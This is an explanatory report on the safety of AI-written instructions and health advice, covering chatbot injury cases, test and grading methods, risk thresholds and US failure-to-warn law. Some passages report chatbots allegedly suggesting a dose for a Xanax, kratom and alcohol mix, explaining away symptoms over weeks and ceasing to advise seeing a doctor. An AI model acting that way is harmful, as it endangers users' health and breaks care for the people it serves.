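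Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old psychology student at the University of California, Merced, died on 31 May 2025. The ABA Journal's *Parents accuse ChatGPT of assisting in son’s drug-induced death* reports that his parents allege GPT-4o advised him that day to take Xanax, a brand of alprazolam, for nausea caused by kratom, a herbal supplement. He had also discussed alcohol. Alcohol and Xanax both slow breathing, and kratom may add to the effect.

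A lawyer for the family said in a Tech Justice Law press release that ChatGPT did not give him "even the most basic warning that the mix could be fatal". EMARKETER's *New OpenAI lawsuit puts ChatGPT Health under scrutiny* reports that the chatbot did call the combination unsafe, but did not mention death and went on to suggest a specific dose. If so, the two accounts are compatible. A reader could easily take the suggested dose as a sign that the mixture was safe in that amount.

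OpenAI called Nelson's death heartbreaking in a statement printed in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*. The company said that he had used an earlier version of ChatGPT, which is no longer available, and that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care.

In *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence*, doctors Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk (2025) describe a 60-year-old man who wanted to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced table salt with sodium bromide for three months. He arrived at a hospital convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him, began to hallucinate, and stayed for three weeks while doctors treated him for bromide poisoning.

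The doctors never saw the man's conversation, but they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride. Its answer included bromide and a note that context mattered, but no specific health warning or question about why they wanted to know. Bromide can replace chloride in some uses, such as cleaning, so the man may have received a correct answer to a question he hadn't fully explained.

Doctors could be confident that bromide had made the man ill, but nobody knows exactly what the chatbot told him. Wan's messages, by contrast, survive in great detail, and the dispute is about what killed her.

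### Manuals and workplace procedures

All four people got their advice directly from a chatbot. An injury caused by an AI-written manual or work procedure would be harder to recognise. A chatbot user often has a record of the conversation, but a worker who gets hurt while following a lockout procedure sees only the employer's name on it. An investigator would check whether the procedure omitted a power supply, but might have no reason to ask whether an AI drafted it.

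FDA inspectors learned about the Michigan drug maker's AI agents because the owner told them, and WorkSafeNB found faulty AI-drafted policies by reading them. The first problem might have gone undiscovered if the owner hadn't mentioned the agents, and the second if WorkSafeNB had read the policies less carefully.

Even if no injuries were reported, that would be weak evidence that AI-written manuals are safe. Whenever an instruction contributes to an accident, investigators could ask who or what drafted it and who checked it, which would improve the evidence with little effort.

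### The limits of incident reports

Incident reports don't show how often advice from a chatbot hurts people, because they don't count the people who used it safely. By comparison, Pais and colleagues cite research that puts the error rate in pharmacy dispensing at about 1.5%. Researchers could calculate that rate because they knew how many prescriptions they had checked. Nobody has a similar count for people who ask a chatbot about their medicines and then act on the answer.

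Dividing the known cases by the number of users wouldn't give a reliable injury rate. ArentFox Schiff estimates that more than 230 million people use GPT-4o each week. If the model had seriously injured one in a million of them, more than 230 people would have been hurt, and most of those injuries might never reach a court or a medical journal. A person who took the wrong dose and recovered may not have connected their illness to the chatbot's advice. Someone who died alone may have left a conversation that nobody read. But news coverage can also encourage people to blame a chatbot for an illness it didn't cause.

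Lawsuits are a particularly selective source because lawyers choose cases with serious injuries and damaging messages. A complaint also gives only the plaintiff's side; Winters's account of what his doctors concluded, for example, comes from his own complaint. ArentFox Schiff counts more than 24 suits against chatbot developers over 18 months, but many of them, such as the one over the suicide of 16-year-old Adam Raine, concern emotional dependence more than faulty instructions.

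Incident reports also leave out harm that a chatbot prevented. A woman whom ChatGPT sends to an emergency department in time has no reason to sue, and her doctors may never learn that a chatbot told her to come. To know whether chatbots do more harm than good, researchers have to compare people who use them with similar people who don't, as the trial in Kenya did for clinicians.

Structured tests can provide a failure rate. ArentFox Schiff describes a Mount Sinai test in which ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health product, underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies. The cases were invented, so this figure doesn't measure how often the product makes this error with real users.

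Incident reports are better for finding failures that such tests don't cover. Wan's plan developed over four weeks and Winters's over a year. In both cases the chatbot allegedly explained away one symptom after another, and Winters says it eventually stopped advising a visit to a doctor. OpenAI has acknowledged, in connection with Raine's death, that its safeguards can "degrade" in long conversations. Most studies in the earlier sections tested a single document, question or short conversation, so they would have missed a problem that appears only after weeks of use.

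## How to test instructions before release

Incident reports come only after an injury, so a deployer also has to look for errors before releasing a text. Published error rates vary too much to replace this testing. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of AI-written medical summaries, notes that reported hallucination rates range from 1.47% to 61.6%. It also cites a review of 30 such studies, only one of which analysed the risk to patients.

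### A test procedure

A deployer can assemble a procedure from methods that regulators and researchers already use. Take the dough mixer whose blades keep turning for 20 seconds after the motor stops. Before releasing its manual, the manufacturer could do the following:

1. Trace every hazard to a passage. The company lists the hazards that remain after design changes and guards, and finds the passage that deals with each one. If nothing tells cleaners to wait 20 seconds before opening the lid, the draft fails. The list should come from the hazard analysis and not from an older manual, which may have gaps of its own. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, compared 98 reference notes by clinicians with transcripts of the consultations and found at least one material discrepancy in every note.
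2. Trace every passage to a source. This catches inventions. Each figure, step and reassurance needs support in a current, approved document, which Gangopadhyay and colleagues suggest experts rate as direct, partial, absent or contradictory. "The lid is safe to open once the motor is silent" contradicts the hazard analysis, so it has to go.
3. Check values and units by rule. Ordinary software compares every number, unit and mandatory word with the source, and would catch "2 seconds" or a "shall" that has become "should". It can also redo calculations, such as a dose based on a child's weight. *AusClinBench* (2026), which tests models on Australian clinical policy, scores answers by fixed rules in this way, so the same answer always gets the same score.
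4. Score the errors by severity. Experts grade each error by the harm it could cause, using definitions they agreed on beforehand.
5. Run a user test. Cleaners find and explain the instructions, then carry them out on a mixer that has no power. The FDA's *Label Comprehension Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products* (2010) recommends measuring participants' literacy directly, because education is a poor guide to it. It also recommends following each yes-or-no question with an open one, since a guess is right half the time.
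6. Have a qualified person approve the text. This person sees the results of every check, has the authority to reject the draft, and records the reasons for the decision.
7. Monitor use, and retest after changes. The company records which model, prompt and source documents produced each text, so that one complaint can lead it to every text with the same fault. If the model, the prompt or the mixer changes, it repeats the checks on the affected texts. The FDA may likewise require a new comprehension study when a company proposes a substantive change to a label's directions or warnings.

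The user test comes late because the company would have to repeat it if a later check changed the wording.

Nobody can approve each of a chatbot's answers before a user reads it, so the deployer can only run the content checks on a sample of conversations. This makes monitoring more important for a chatbot than for a manual. The sample should include some conversations that continue for weeks, as Bowen Wan's did.

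### Scoring errors by severity

An average score doesn't show whether a manual leaves out a deadly hazard, because it treats all hazards as equally important. Suppose the mixer manual should cover 40 hazards and covers 38. Leaving out the turning blades and a second power supply could kill someone, but the manual would still score 95%, the same as if it had left out a noisy fan and a sticky label.

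Chang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantic Accuracy*, developed a score that takes consequences into account, for models that interpret instructions from air traffic controllers. Forty controllers in three countries rated how serious it would be to miss or misunderstand each kind of information. The researchers turned the ratings into weights, such as 1.0 for an altitude and 0.4 for a radio frequency. They then combined the results for each instruction with a geometric mean:

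score = exp( Σ wᵢ ln(ε + mᵢ) / Σ wᵢ )

Here wᵢ is the weight of item i, mᵢ is 1 if the model got it right and 0 if not, and ε is 0.00001, which avoids taking the logarithm of zero. When a model changed flight level 240 to 250, its score was still 0.68 under an ordinary weighted average, but its geometric score was 0.02.

The same formula works for the children's syrup. Suppose the label needs four items, with illustrative weights of 1.0 for the dose, 1.0 for the six-hour interval, 0.6 for the measuring device and 0.2 for storage advice.

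| Missing item | Share of items present | Weighted average | Geometric score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage advice | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.44 |
| Six-hour interval | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.02 |

Chang and colleagues also asked controllers to rate how acceptable 200 of the models' outputs were. Their ratings correlated at 0.68 with the geometric score, 0.59 with the weighted average and 0.44 with a standard accuracy measure. The controllers seem to agree that many correct details can't make up for one dangerous mistake.

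The geometric score works less well for long texts, because each item is a small part of the total. If the 40 hazards in the mixer manual have equal weights, a draft that misses one still scores 0.75, and a draft that misses two scores 0.56. Unequal weights would lower these scores but wouldn't remove the problem. The problem hardly arises for an air traffic instruction, which contains only a few items. For a manual, it is safer to fail any draft that omits a hazard that could kill or seriously injure someone, whatever its score. The company can then use scores to compare the drafts that pass.

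Severity grades are useful only if different graders roughly agree. Fox and colleagues had two leading models grade the importance of details in medical consultations, and their agreement was barely better than chance (kappa 0.18). Kappa rose to 0.66 with written definitions, although the pair of models and the set of details also changed. An independent clinician who used the definitions matched 9 of 12 grades exactly and was one grade away on the other three. Wu and colleagues based their severity scale on the World Health Organization's definitions of harm, which a hospital could also use.

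A company that tests graders should count underrated errors separately, because underrating an error is usually worse than overrating it. In a second task, Chang and colleagues had models judge whether a pilot had repeated an instruction correctly and how serious any mistake was. GPT-4o mini rated the risk too low in 45.9% of 1,000 cases and Qwen-Plus in 4.9%, although the two models had scored almost the same on interpreting instructions. The researchers deliberately put mistakes into 70% of the cases, so these are not rates for real traffic.

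### How many texts to check

A hospital that plans to produce thousands of discharge instructions with a model can check a sample before it adopts the system. Suppose it checks n independent texts and finds no serious errors. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how drug companies use it, as regulators require, for side effects that never appeared in a trial.

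| Failure rate to rule out | Clean texts needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

Thirty clean texts might reassure a busy manager, but they are compatible with a failure rate of nearly 10%.

A good system can also fail this test. A system with a true failure rate of 0.1% has a 26% chance of producing at least one failure in 299 texts. A hospital that wants to allow for one failure needs 473 texts to show a rate below 1%, and has to choose that number before testing. If it keeps adding texts until the result looks good, the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

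A text counts as clean only if the checkers would have noticed an error. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thorough the search was whenever a study reports no harm. If the checkers notice 60% of serious errors, the hospital needs 498 texts that look clean, not 299, to show a rate below 1%. The calculation also applies to each group separately. If only 20 of the 299 texts are for babies, the failure rate for those texts could be as high as 14%.

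The calculation assumes that an error in one text doesn't make an error in another more likely. This is often false for texts from one model, because they share training, a prompt and source documents. If the prompt leads the model to leave out the minimum interval between doses for medicines taken only when needed, the model may leave it out on every such label. Suppose the 299 texts cover only 30 of the several hundred medicines the hospital uses, and the texts for each medicine are either all correct or all wrong. The hospital has then in effect checked only 30 cases, and the upper bound is about 10% instead of 1%.

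More often, the texts share only some of their errors. A formula that Kish published in 1965 estimates how many independent texts a sample is worth:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here r is the average correlation between errors in different texts. Even if r is only 0.01, 299 texts provide about as much information as 75 independent ones, which raises the upper bound to roughly 4%. Checking more texts of the same kind helps less and less, because the effective sample size can't exceed 1/r, which is 100 here.

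The rule of three still holds for a finished batch if the hospital samples it at random, whatever caused the errors. It doesn't hold when the sample comes from one ward or a few medicines, or when the hospital applies the result to texts the model hasn't written yet. Even a 0.1% failure rate could mean that every label for one rare medicine is wrong, so the hospital should spread its sample across medicines and deliberately include the dangerous ones.

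Small user tests are also imprecise. If 16 of 20 people pass, which is the working pass mark for EU leaflets, the true rate could be from about 56% to 94%. The FDA recommends a stricter method, in which the company sets a target beforehand and succeeds only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval is above it. With a target of 80%, a group of 20 would pass only if all 20 understood the message. A group of 100 would pass if 90 understood it, since the lower end would be about 82%.

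Twenty people are enough to find most serious problems with the wording. If a sentence confuses one reader in five, there's a 99% chance that it will confuse at least one of the 20. A company can use small groups to improve the text and a larger one to show that people understand it. The FDA warns that even a good comprehension result does not predict how people will use a medicine.

### Errors that get past reviewers

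Suppose a hospital's model drafts 10,000 texts, 2% of them have a serious error, and reviewers catch 60% of the faulty ones. Then 200 texts are faulty, the reviewers stop 120, and 80 reach patients. If the reviewers instead missed two-thirds of the faulty texts, as the doctors did in the experiment by Biro and colleagues, about 133 would reach patients.

Improving the drafts can help more than improving the review. If the hospital cut the model's error rate to 0.5%, only 50 texts would be faulty. Reviewers might become less careful as errors became rarer, but even if they caught nothing, fewer errors would reach patients than in the original case.

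The number of errors a hospital's reviewers catch doesn't show how many they miss. A count of 120 could mean they caught 60% of 200 errors or 30% of 400. One way to tell is to plant known errors in some drafts, see how many the reviewers find, and remove any they miss before release. The planted errors should include omissions.

### Models as graders

A hospital can also have a second model compare each draft with its source and list the errors or score the draft. This makes it affordable to check all 10,000 texts. *Evaluating Metrics for Safety with LLM-as-Judges* (Clegg, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) examines whether such a grader could provide good enough evidence for a safety claim. Its example is a risk assessment before surgery. If a patient has ever received the cancer drug bleomycin, even years earlier, the high oxygen levels used under anaesthetic can cause fatal lung damage. The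 only mention of the drug may be deep in the patient's record.

In their demonstration, one model plays the anaesthetist and writes the assessment, while others play specialists and write their own. A grading model then compares them and gives a score out of 100:

| Part of the score | Weight |
|---|---|
| Coverage of the specialist's risks | 30% |
| Critical items | 30% |
| Correctness and specificity | 20% |
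| Order of priorities | 10% |
| Usable actions | 10% |

If the anaesthetist's assessment misses a critical item, the score for that part can't exceed 0.4. An otherwise perfect assessment that missed one critical risk out of ten would still score 79, which counts as medium agreement. The design therefore also caps the total at 69 and sends the case to a human. This follows the same logic as failing a manual that omits a fatal hazard.

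Clegg and colleagues object to relying on such a score for several reasons. According to the grader's output, coverage was calculated by dividing the matched risks by the total, but the prompt didn't specify that formula, and a language model may produce a plausible number without doing the division. It might also fail to match "SpO₂" with "arterial oxygen saturation", which means the same thing. The prompt included an instruction to "penalise" inaccuracies but didn't specify by how much. Specificity is scored only on the risks that the assessment mentions, so a perfect specificity score can make an incomplete assessment look better. The cap never applies if the anaesthetist model and the specialist model both miss bleomycin.

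They recommend using ordinary program code for calculations, citing the evidence for each judgment, and having a human review critical cases when graders disagree. They didn't measure how often their grader failed, so these objections show how it could go wrong but not how likely that is.

They also wrote that people could find omissions only by comparing the output with its source by hand. Fox and colleagues have since tested this, using 495 pairs of medical notes that were identical except for one error. A score of 0.5 means the grader could not tell the faulty note from the good one. Eight versions of a grader scored between 0.79 and 0.94 when the error was something added or altered, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 when a fact was missing. Running the grader eight times, or telling it to look for missing information, didn't make it good enough to use.

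This is probably because an omission leaves no text for the model to examine. The graders did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked whether the note contained each one. The company traces hazards in the mixer manual the same way. The next table applies the study's detection rates to 10,000 texts, 200 of which have an omission.

| Method | Faulty texts flagged | Good texts flagged |
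|---|---|---|
| One yes-or-no question on accuracy and completeness | 81 | 3,116 |
| One prompt to list the facts and check each | 74 | 608 |
| Separate software steps to list the facts and check each | 49 | 265 |

The software steps would give reviewers 314 texts to examine, and about one in six would have a real omission. That's a manageable number, but the method would miss 151 of the 200 faulty texts. Fox and colleagues also found that the settings from their test didn't carry over to notes from commercial products, so a deployer would have to adjust the grader using its own texts.

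Both improved methods failed when the missing fact appeared elsewhere in the note. A manual could have the same fault if it mentions the 20-second wait in a table of technical data but not in the cleaning steps. The grader should therefore check whether the cleaning steps include the wait before the cleaner opens the lid.

Adding more model graders helps less than it seems. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. By the Kish formula, the nine together provided about as much information as two independent graders. On one set of questions, they were right only 90.9% of the time when all nine agreed, whereas independent graders would almost never all be wrong. The models' shared errors would cause the same problem in safety checks, though the study did not test those.

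Researchers disagree on whether mixing models from different developers avoids correlated errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer made more similar errors, but *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that graders from different providers were about as correlated as graders from the same one. Even using a different kind of grader may not help much. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of Jev, a different type of model built for making decisions.

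Models also rate severity unreliably. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026), a grading model flagged 50.0% of clinical decisions as potentially unsafe, compared with 23.5% in a reference standard based on clinicians' judgments. So many false alarms would waste reviewers' time and might lead them to ignore the grader. For now, a grader can help reviewers choose which drafts need a closer look, but the hospital shouldn't release a draft just because the grader didn't flag it.

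### How safe is safe enough

A deployer that has measured a model's failure rate still needs a limit to compare it with. It could require the model's texts to be at least as good as a competent human writer's. European transport regulation has a similar principle called GAMAB, from the French for "generally at least as good as". *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) describes growing interest in the same approach for self-driving cars, which would have to perform statistically better than human drivers.

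The main argument for this standard is that patients will get instructions whether or not a model writes them. If doctors make serious errors in 2% of their texts and a model in 1%, a hospital that rejects the model gives patients 100 more texts with serious errors for every 10,000. A comparison is also easier to do fairly. The same reviewers can check both sets of texts without knowing who wrote which, so errors they tend to miss affect both results.

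But the hospital often doesn't know how well people do. *AusClinBench* reports a score of 56% on Australia's rules for authorising subsidised medicines but gives no clinicians' score for comparison. The standard also depends on which people are tested. In a randomised study by Wu and colleagues, 101 American physicians gave better advice with a model's help than without it, but still scored below many AI systems working alone. A hospital that used unaided physicians as its standard might therefore accept a system that makes many avoidable errors.

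The standard can also fall over time. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that comparisons with a changing baseline can let the total risk rise without anyone noticing. This could happen with manuals if models write most of them and manufacturers compare each new model with the previous one. Equal error rates also don't guarantee equal danger, because a flaw in a prompt can remove a warning from every manual a company publishes that year, while a tired technical writer may leave it out of one.

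The alternative is to set a fixed maximum risk, whoever writes the text. As van Veen explains in *Is it safe enough?* (2014), European rail rules let companies compare a new system with a similar one, but also set an absolute limit. If a technical system's failure could directly cause a catastrophe, the company need not reduce the risk further once the system fails no more than once in a billion operating hours. A fixed limit on instructions would give a child the same protection from a triple dose whether a model or a pharmacist wrote the label. It might also show that some human-written texts have never been good enough.

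A strict limit is hard to verify, though. Showing that fewer than one text in 100,000 has a fatal error would require checking about 300,000 independent texts and finding no fatal errors. The company would therefore have to rely partly on design, for example by having software copy the dose from an approved database so that the model can't change it. The limit can also be arbitrary. Van Veen notes that when organisations draw up their own risk tables, one may tolerate a risk that another calls unacceptable.

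Many industries set a fixed maximum for risk and also require companies to keep reducing risk below it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes an arrangement in which a risk above the maximum is unacceptable, and a risk in a band below it must be made "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). This means the company must add safeguards until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (2025) applies this British principle to complex models in safety-critical work, where too much caution can also do harm by keeping out a useful technology.

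The two standards conflict most sharply when the model makes fewer errors than people but still exceeds the limit. Suppose a hospital allows potentially fatal errors in at most 0.1% of its texts, its doctors make them in 0.3% and its model in 0.2%. Rejecting the model would leave patients with the doctors' more dangerous texts, since the hospital can't stop giving instructions. The sensible choice is probably to use the model and add checks until the rate falls below 0.1%. The hospital would then use the comparison with doctors to choose who writes the drafts, and the fixed limit to judge how much more work they need before release. A manufacturer with a new mixer has less excuse for exceeding the limit, because it can delay the launch until the manual is good enough.

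## How courts judge an inadequate warning

When someone is hurt despite a label or manual, a court may have to decide whether the text was adequate. People have brought such claims for over a century, and the judgments describe real injuries and often quote the label word for word. The judgments are not a fair sample of bad warnings, because lawyers are selective about the cases they take, as in the chatbot lawsuits, and companies usually settle claims they would clearly lose. The disputes that reach judgment therefore tend to be close. Many appeal rulings decide only that a jury could reasonably have found a warning inadequate. Judges and juries also know how the accident happened, which can make a missing warning seem more obviously necessary than it did to the writer. People wrote all the warnings in the cases below.

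### What an injured person has to prove

American lawyers call this kind of claim failure to warn. State law governs it and the details vary, but the claimant generally has to prove five things:

1. **Duty:** the defendant owed users a warning, usually because it made or sold the product.
2. **Foreseeable risk:** the defendant knew or should have known of the danger.
3. **Inadequacy:** the warning or instructions were missing or not good enough.
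4. **Causation:** an adequate warning would have prevented the injury.
5. **Injury:** the claimant suffered actual harm.

Suppose a cleaner loses a finger in the dough mixer whose blades turn for 20 seconds after the motor stops. The cleaner would have to show that the manufacturer could have foreseen someone opening the lid too early, that the manual didn't say to wait, and that the cleaner would have waited if it had.

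A manufacturer can be liable for an inadequate warning even if it didn't foresee the exact accident. In *Moran v. Faberge* (1975), a teenager poured cologne over a lit candle to scent it, and the flames burned her friend. Maryland's highest court upheld the friend's claim because it was foreseeable that cologne would come near a flame somehow, and a flammability warning would have cost almost nothing to print.

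Many courts rely on the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), a summary of US law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, professors and lawyers. Section 2 says that a product can be defective in its manufacture, in its design, or "because of inadequate instructions or warnings". Under section 2(c), instructions or warnings are inadequate if reasonable ones could have reduced or avoided the product's foreseeable risks, and leaving them out makes the product "not reasonably safe". The second condition matters because a claimant can nearly always think of another sentence that would have reduced some risk.

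A claimant can often sue under both strict liability and negligence. Strict liability concerns the condition of the product, including its warnings, while negligence concerns whether the company took reasonable care. In theory this makes strict liability easier to prove, but a company cannot warn of a danger that nobody could have discovered. In *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas* (1991), an asbestos case, California's Supreme Court therefore limited strict liability to risks that were known or knowable from the best science of the time. Even under this limit, if a company's own tests suggested that a product was safe while other scientists had found a danger, leaving out the warning might have been reasonable, which would defeat a negligence claim but not a strict liability claim.

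Section 2(c) narrows the difference further by applying the word "reasonable" to the warning itself. In *Olson v. Prosoco* (1994), Iowa's Supreme Court saw no real distinction and told courts to treat these claims as negligence. According to Torys' *Who is responsible when AI causes harm?*, Canada bases all product liability on negligence.

### What makes a warning adequate

Some of the clearest cases involve omissions. Antonio Benedi, who regularly drank wine with dinner, took Extra-Strength Tylenol for flu at the recommended dose and needed a liver transplant. The label did not mention alcohol, although medical journals had already described the danger. A jury awarded him more than $8 million, and a federal appeals court upheld the award in *Benedi v. McNeil-P.P.C.* (1995). Directions on such a label can be dangerous for a large group of users even if every statement is correct.

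It is harder to predict how much detail a court will expect. In *Burch v. Amsterdam Corp.* (1976), a floor adhesive's label called it extremely flammable and told users to keep it away from open flames. The user left a gas stove's pilot light burning, and the vapour caught fire. The court held that a jury could find the label inadequate because it didn't mention pilot lights. But in *Hood v. Ryobi America* (1999), a man removed the guards from a power saw, despite several warnings not to, and the blade flew off. He argued that he thought the guards only kept his fingers and clothing away from the blade, and that nobody had told him the blade could come loose. The court ruled for the manufacturer.

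The two cases differ in what the reader had to work out. The saw's owner only had to leave the guards on, without needing to know why, while someone laying tiles had to realise that a tiny flame inside a stove counted as an open flame. This suggests that a warning can be brief about consequences if it names the action precisely, although the courts didn't state such a rule. Andrews reports that people understand specific information better than general advice such as "read the label", but advises against lengthening a text just to be specific.

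Courts have also considered whether adding to a warning makes it less effective. The court in *Moran* saw almost no drawback to extra words, but in *Cotton v. Buckeye Gas Products* (1988), a case about propane cylinders, a federal appeals court objected that each added item "dilutes the punch of every other item". It held that the supplier did not have to list every way its gas could catch fire. As an earlier section explained, the experiments support this argument only indirectly, but the argument gives some protection to a company that leaves out a minor hazard to keep a serious one visible.

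The decision in *Spruill v. Boyle-Midway* (1962) depended on how prominent and how strong the warning was. A 14-month-old child died after drinking furniture polish that his mother had left within reach. The front of the bottle warned in capitals that the polish could catch fire. The back said in tiny print, after the directions, that it "may be harmful if swallowed, especially by children". Expert evidence suggested that a teaspoonful could kill a small child. The court upheld the jury's verdict for the family, partly because the large fire warning could draw attention away from the small poison warning.

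Reassuring words can weaken an otherwise correct warning. In *Maize v. Atlantic Refining* (1945), a woman died from the fumes of a cleaning fluid called Safety-Kleen. The can told users not to inhale the fumes and to ventilate the room, but the word "Safety" was much larger. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that a jury could find that the name had led her to take the caution less seriously. A reviewer who checked only for the required caution would have approved the can.

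American courts disagree about when a warning must be in a language other than English. In *Ramirez v. Plough* (1993), a mother who could read only Spanish gave her baby aspirin. The baby developed Reye's syndrome, a rare disease that can damage the brain, and was left severely disabled. The label warned of the syndrome, but only in English. California's Supreme Court ruled for the manufacturer because the FDA required only English, and because it thought regulators were better placed than juries to choose among dozens of languages. But in *Stanley Industries v. W.M. Barr* (1992), a federal court in Florida let a jury decide a similar question about linseed oil used by two Spanish-speaking workers. The sellers had advertised to Spanish speakers in Miami, so they could expect customers who might not understand the label.

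A warning may need a symbol when users can't read well in any language. Two farm workers from Puerto Rico died after using the pesticide parathion, which had a detailed English label but no skull and crossbones. In *Hubbard-Hall Chemical v. Silverman* (1965), a federal appeals court held that a jury could find the label inadequate because the manufacturer should have expected such workers to use the product.

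A warning also has to be usable at the moment of danger. Sidley cites *Dalton v. Animas* (2012), in which a federal court in Kentucky said an insulin pump maker had to consider that low blood sugar might impair a user's thinking. An instruction that a calm reader can follow may therefore be inadequate for someone who is confused and shaking.

A company can be required to give instructions about even an obvious danger if the way to avoid it isn't obvious. Luis Liriano, a 17-year-old in his first week at a grocery store, lost a hand in a meat grinder whose guard his employer had removed. Companies generally have no duty to warn of obvious dangers, and anyone can see that a grinder could crush a hand. But a federal appeals court held in *Liriano v. Hobart* (1999) that a warning could also have told him that a guard existed and that he shouldn't use the grinder without it.

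### Why a warning does not excuse an unsafe design

Roberto Martinez, a mechanic in Texas, tried to mount a 16-inch tyre on a 16.5-inch rim. The tyre exploded and injured him badly. The warning on its label was very good by the standards of the cases above. It told users never to mount the tyre on a 16.5-inch rim, warned of severe injury or death, and showed a worker thrown into the air by an exploding tyre.

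In *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire v. Martinez* (1998), Texas's Supreme Court ruled for Martinez despite the tyre's warning, because his claim was about the tyre's design. Other manufacturers had adopted a stronger wire for the tyre's inner edge, which made explosions like the one in this case less likely. The manufacturer, Goodrich, relied on a passage in the 1965 *Restatement*, which said that a product isn't defective if it carries a warning and is safe when the user follows it. The court rejected that argument and followed the newer *Restatement*, which says that if a company can reasonably design a risk out of a product, it must do so instead of relying on a warning that would leave a significant part of the risk.

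The rule gives legal force to the safety engineer's order of preference (design, guard, warn), for much the same reasons. A claimant usually still has to show that a reasonable alternative design existed. If the dough mixer's maker could have fitted a brake at modest cost, even a perfectly worded instruction to wait 20 seconds might not protect the maker from a claim.

### Whether the user would have followed the warning

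Causation is often the hardest element to prove, because nobody can observe what the user would have done with an adequate warning. Some states help the claimant with a heeding presumption, under which the court assumes the user would have read and followed an adequate warning unless the defendant produces evidence to the contrary. In *Technical Chemical v. Jacobs* (1972), the Texas Supreme Court listed ways to rebut the presumption, such as evidence that the user was blind, illiterate, drunk or careless.

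The presumption developed from the passage Goodrich relied on, which let a seller assume that users would heed a warning. Courts reasoned that claimants should benefit from the same assumption when the warning was missing.

New Jersey's Supreme Court gave a more candid justification in *Coffman v. Keene* (1993), the case of an electrician exposed to asbestos. It conceded that evidence about how people behave does not firmly support the presumption, and adopted it as a matter of public policy. The presumption gives manufacturers a stronger reason to warn. It also spares juries from relying on the claimant's speculative, self-serving statement that he would have been careful. It can also help families whose relative has died and cannot testify about what he would have done.

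Other courts put more weight on how people actually behave. In *Riley v. American Honda* (1993), Montana's Supreme Court rejected the presumption, observing that people often don't read warnings, or read them and ignore them. Nevada's Supreme Court rejected it in *Rivera v. Philip Morris* (2009), partly because it preferred to encourage manufacturers to make products safer rather than add more warnings.

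The experiments on compliance suggest that the presumption is roughly right on average and badly wrong in some cases. The average effect in the 2017 meta-analysis is equivalent to a label that raises the share of people who behave safely from 30% to 70%. Someone hurt through unsafe behaviour for lack of a warning comes from the 70% who behave unsafely without one. If the label makes nobody less careful, it would have changed the behaviour of 40 of every 70 such people:

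(0.70 − 0.30) / 0.70 ≈ 57%

Civil courts require a claim to be more likely true than not, so 57% is just enough. But the racquetball players were no more likely to wear eye protection when the sign was better designed, so for them the presumption would nearly always have been false. A court could reasonably apply the presumption more readily to precautions that take a second than to expensive or uncomfortable ones.

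Defendants often argue that the claimant never read the warning, so a better one would have made no difference. Alabama's Supreme Court accepted this argument in *E.R. Squibb & Sons v. Cox* (1985), a case about insulin, but made an exception for warnings whose faults kept the user from reading them. The mother in *Spruill* hadn't read the small print about poison, but her family won because the small print was part of what made the warning inadequate. The defence therefore works better against complaints about a warning's wording than against complaints about its size or placement.

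### Warnings to the doctor instead of the patient

Under what courts call the learned intermediary rule, a manufacturer can meet its duty for most prescription drugs by warning the doctor, who is then responsible for advising the patient. The doctor knows the patient's history and can understand technical information, and the patient can't get the drug without a prescription. A court then asks whether the warning was adequate for a doctor, and whether a better one would have changed the doctor's decision. The rule protects only the manufacturer, so a patient can still sue a doctor who gave careless advice.

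The exceptions mostly cover cases where the doctor plays a smaller part. Courts have required vaccine makers to directly warn people vaccinated at mass clinics, where no doctor assessed them individually. New Jersey's Supreme Court made an exception for drugs advertised to the public in *Perez v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1999), but the Texas Supreme Court refused to do so in *Centocor v. Hamilton* (2012). West Virginia's highest court rejected the whole rule in 2007, and the legislature restored it in 2016.

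In *MacDonald v. Ortho Pharmaceutical* (1985), Massachusetts's highest court made an exception for contraceptive pills, which women often choose themselves and take for long periods between appointments. Carole MacDonald had a stroke after about three years on the pill. Her booklet warned of potentially fatal blood clots in the brain but didn't use the word "stroke". She testified that she wouldn't have taken the pill if it had. The court held that the jury could find the booklet inadequate even if it met the FDA's requirements. To a doctor, "blood clots in the brain" and "stroke" mean nearly the same thing, so a medical reviewer might well have seen no problem.

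Another exception, in Oklahoma, covers drugs for which the FDA requires a warning to patients. John Edwards died of a heart attack after smoking while wearing two nicotine patches. The manufacturer had warned doctors thoroughly about the risk, but its leaflet for patients said only that a nicotine overdose might cause fainting. Oklahoma's Supreme Court ruled in *Edwards v. Basel Pharmaceuticals* (1997) that the warnings to doctors did not automatically protect the company. The leaflet omitted the most important fact, as did many of the simplified texts in the studies of language models.

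### Whether official approval protects the manufacturer

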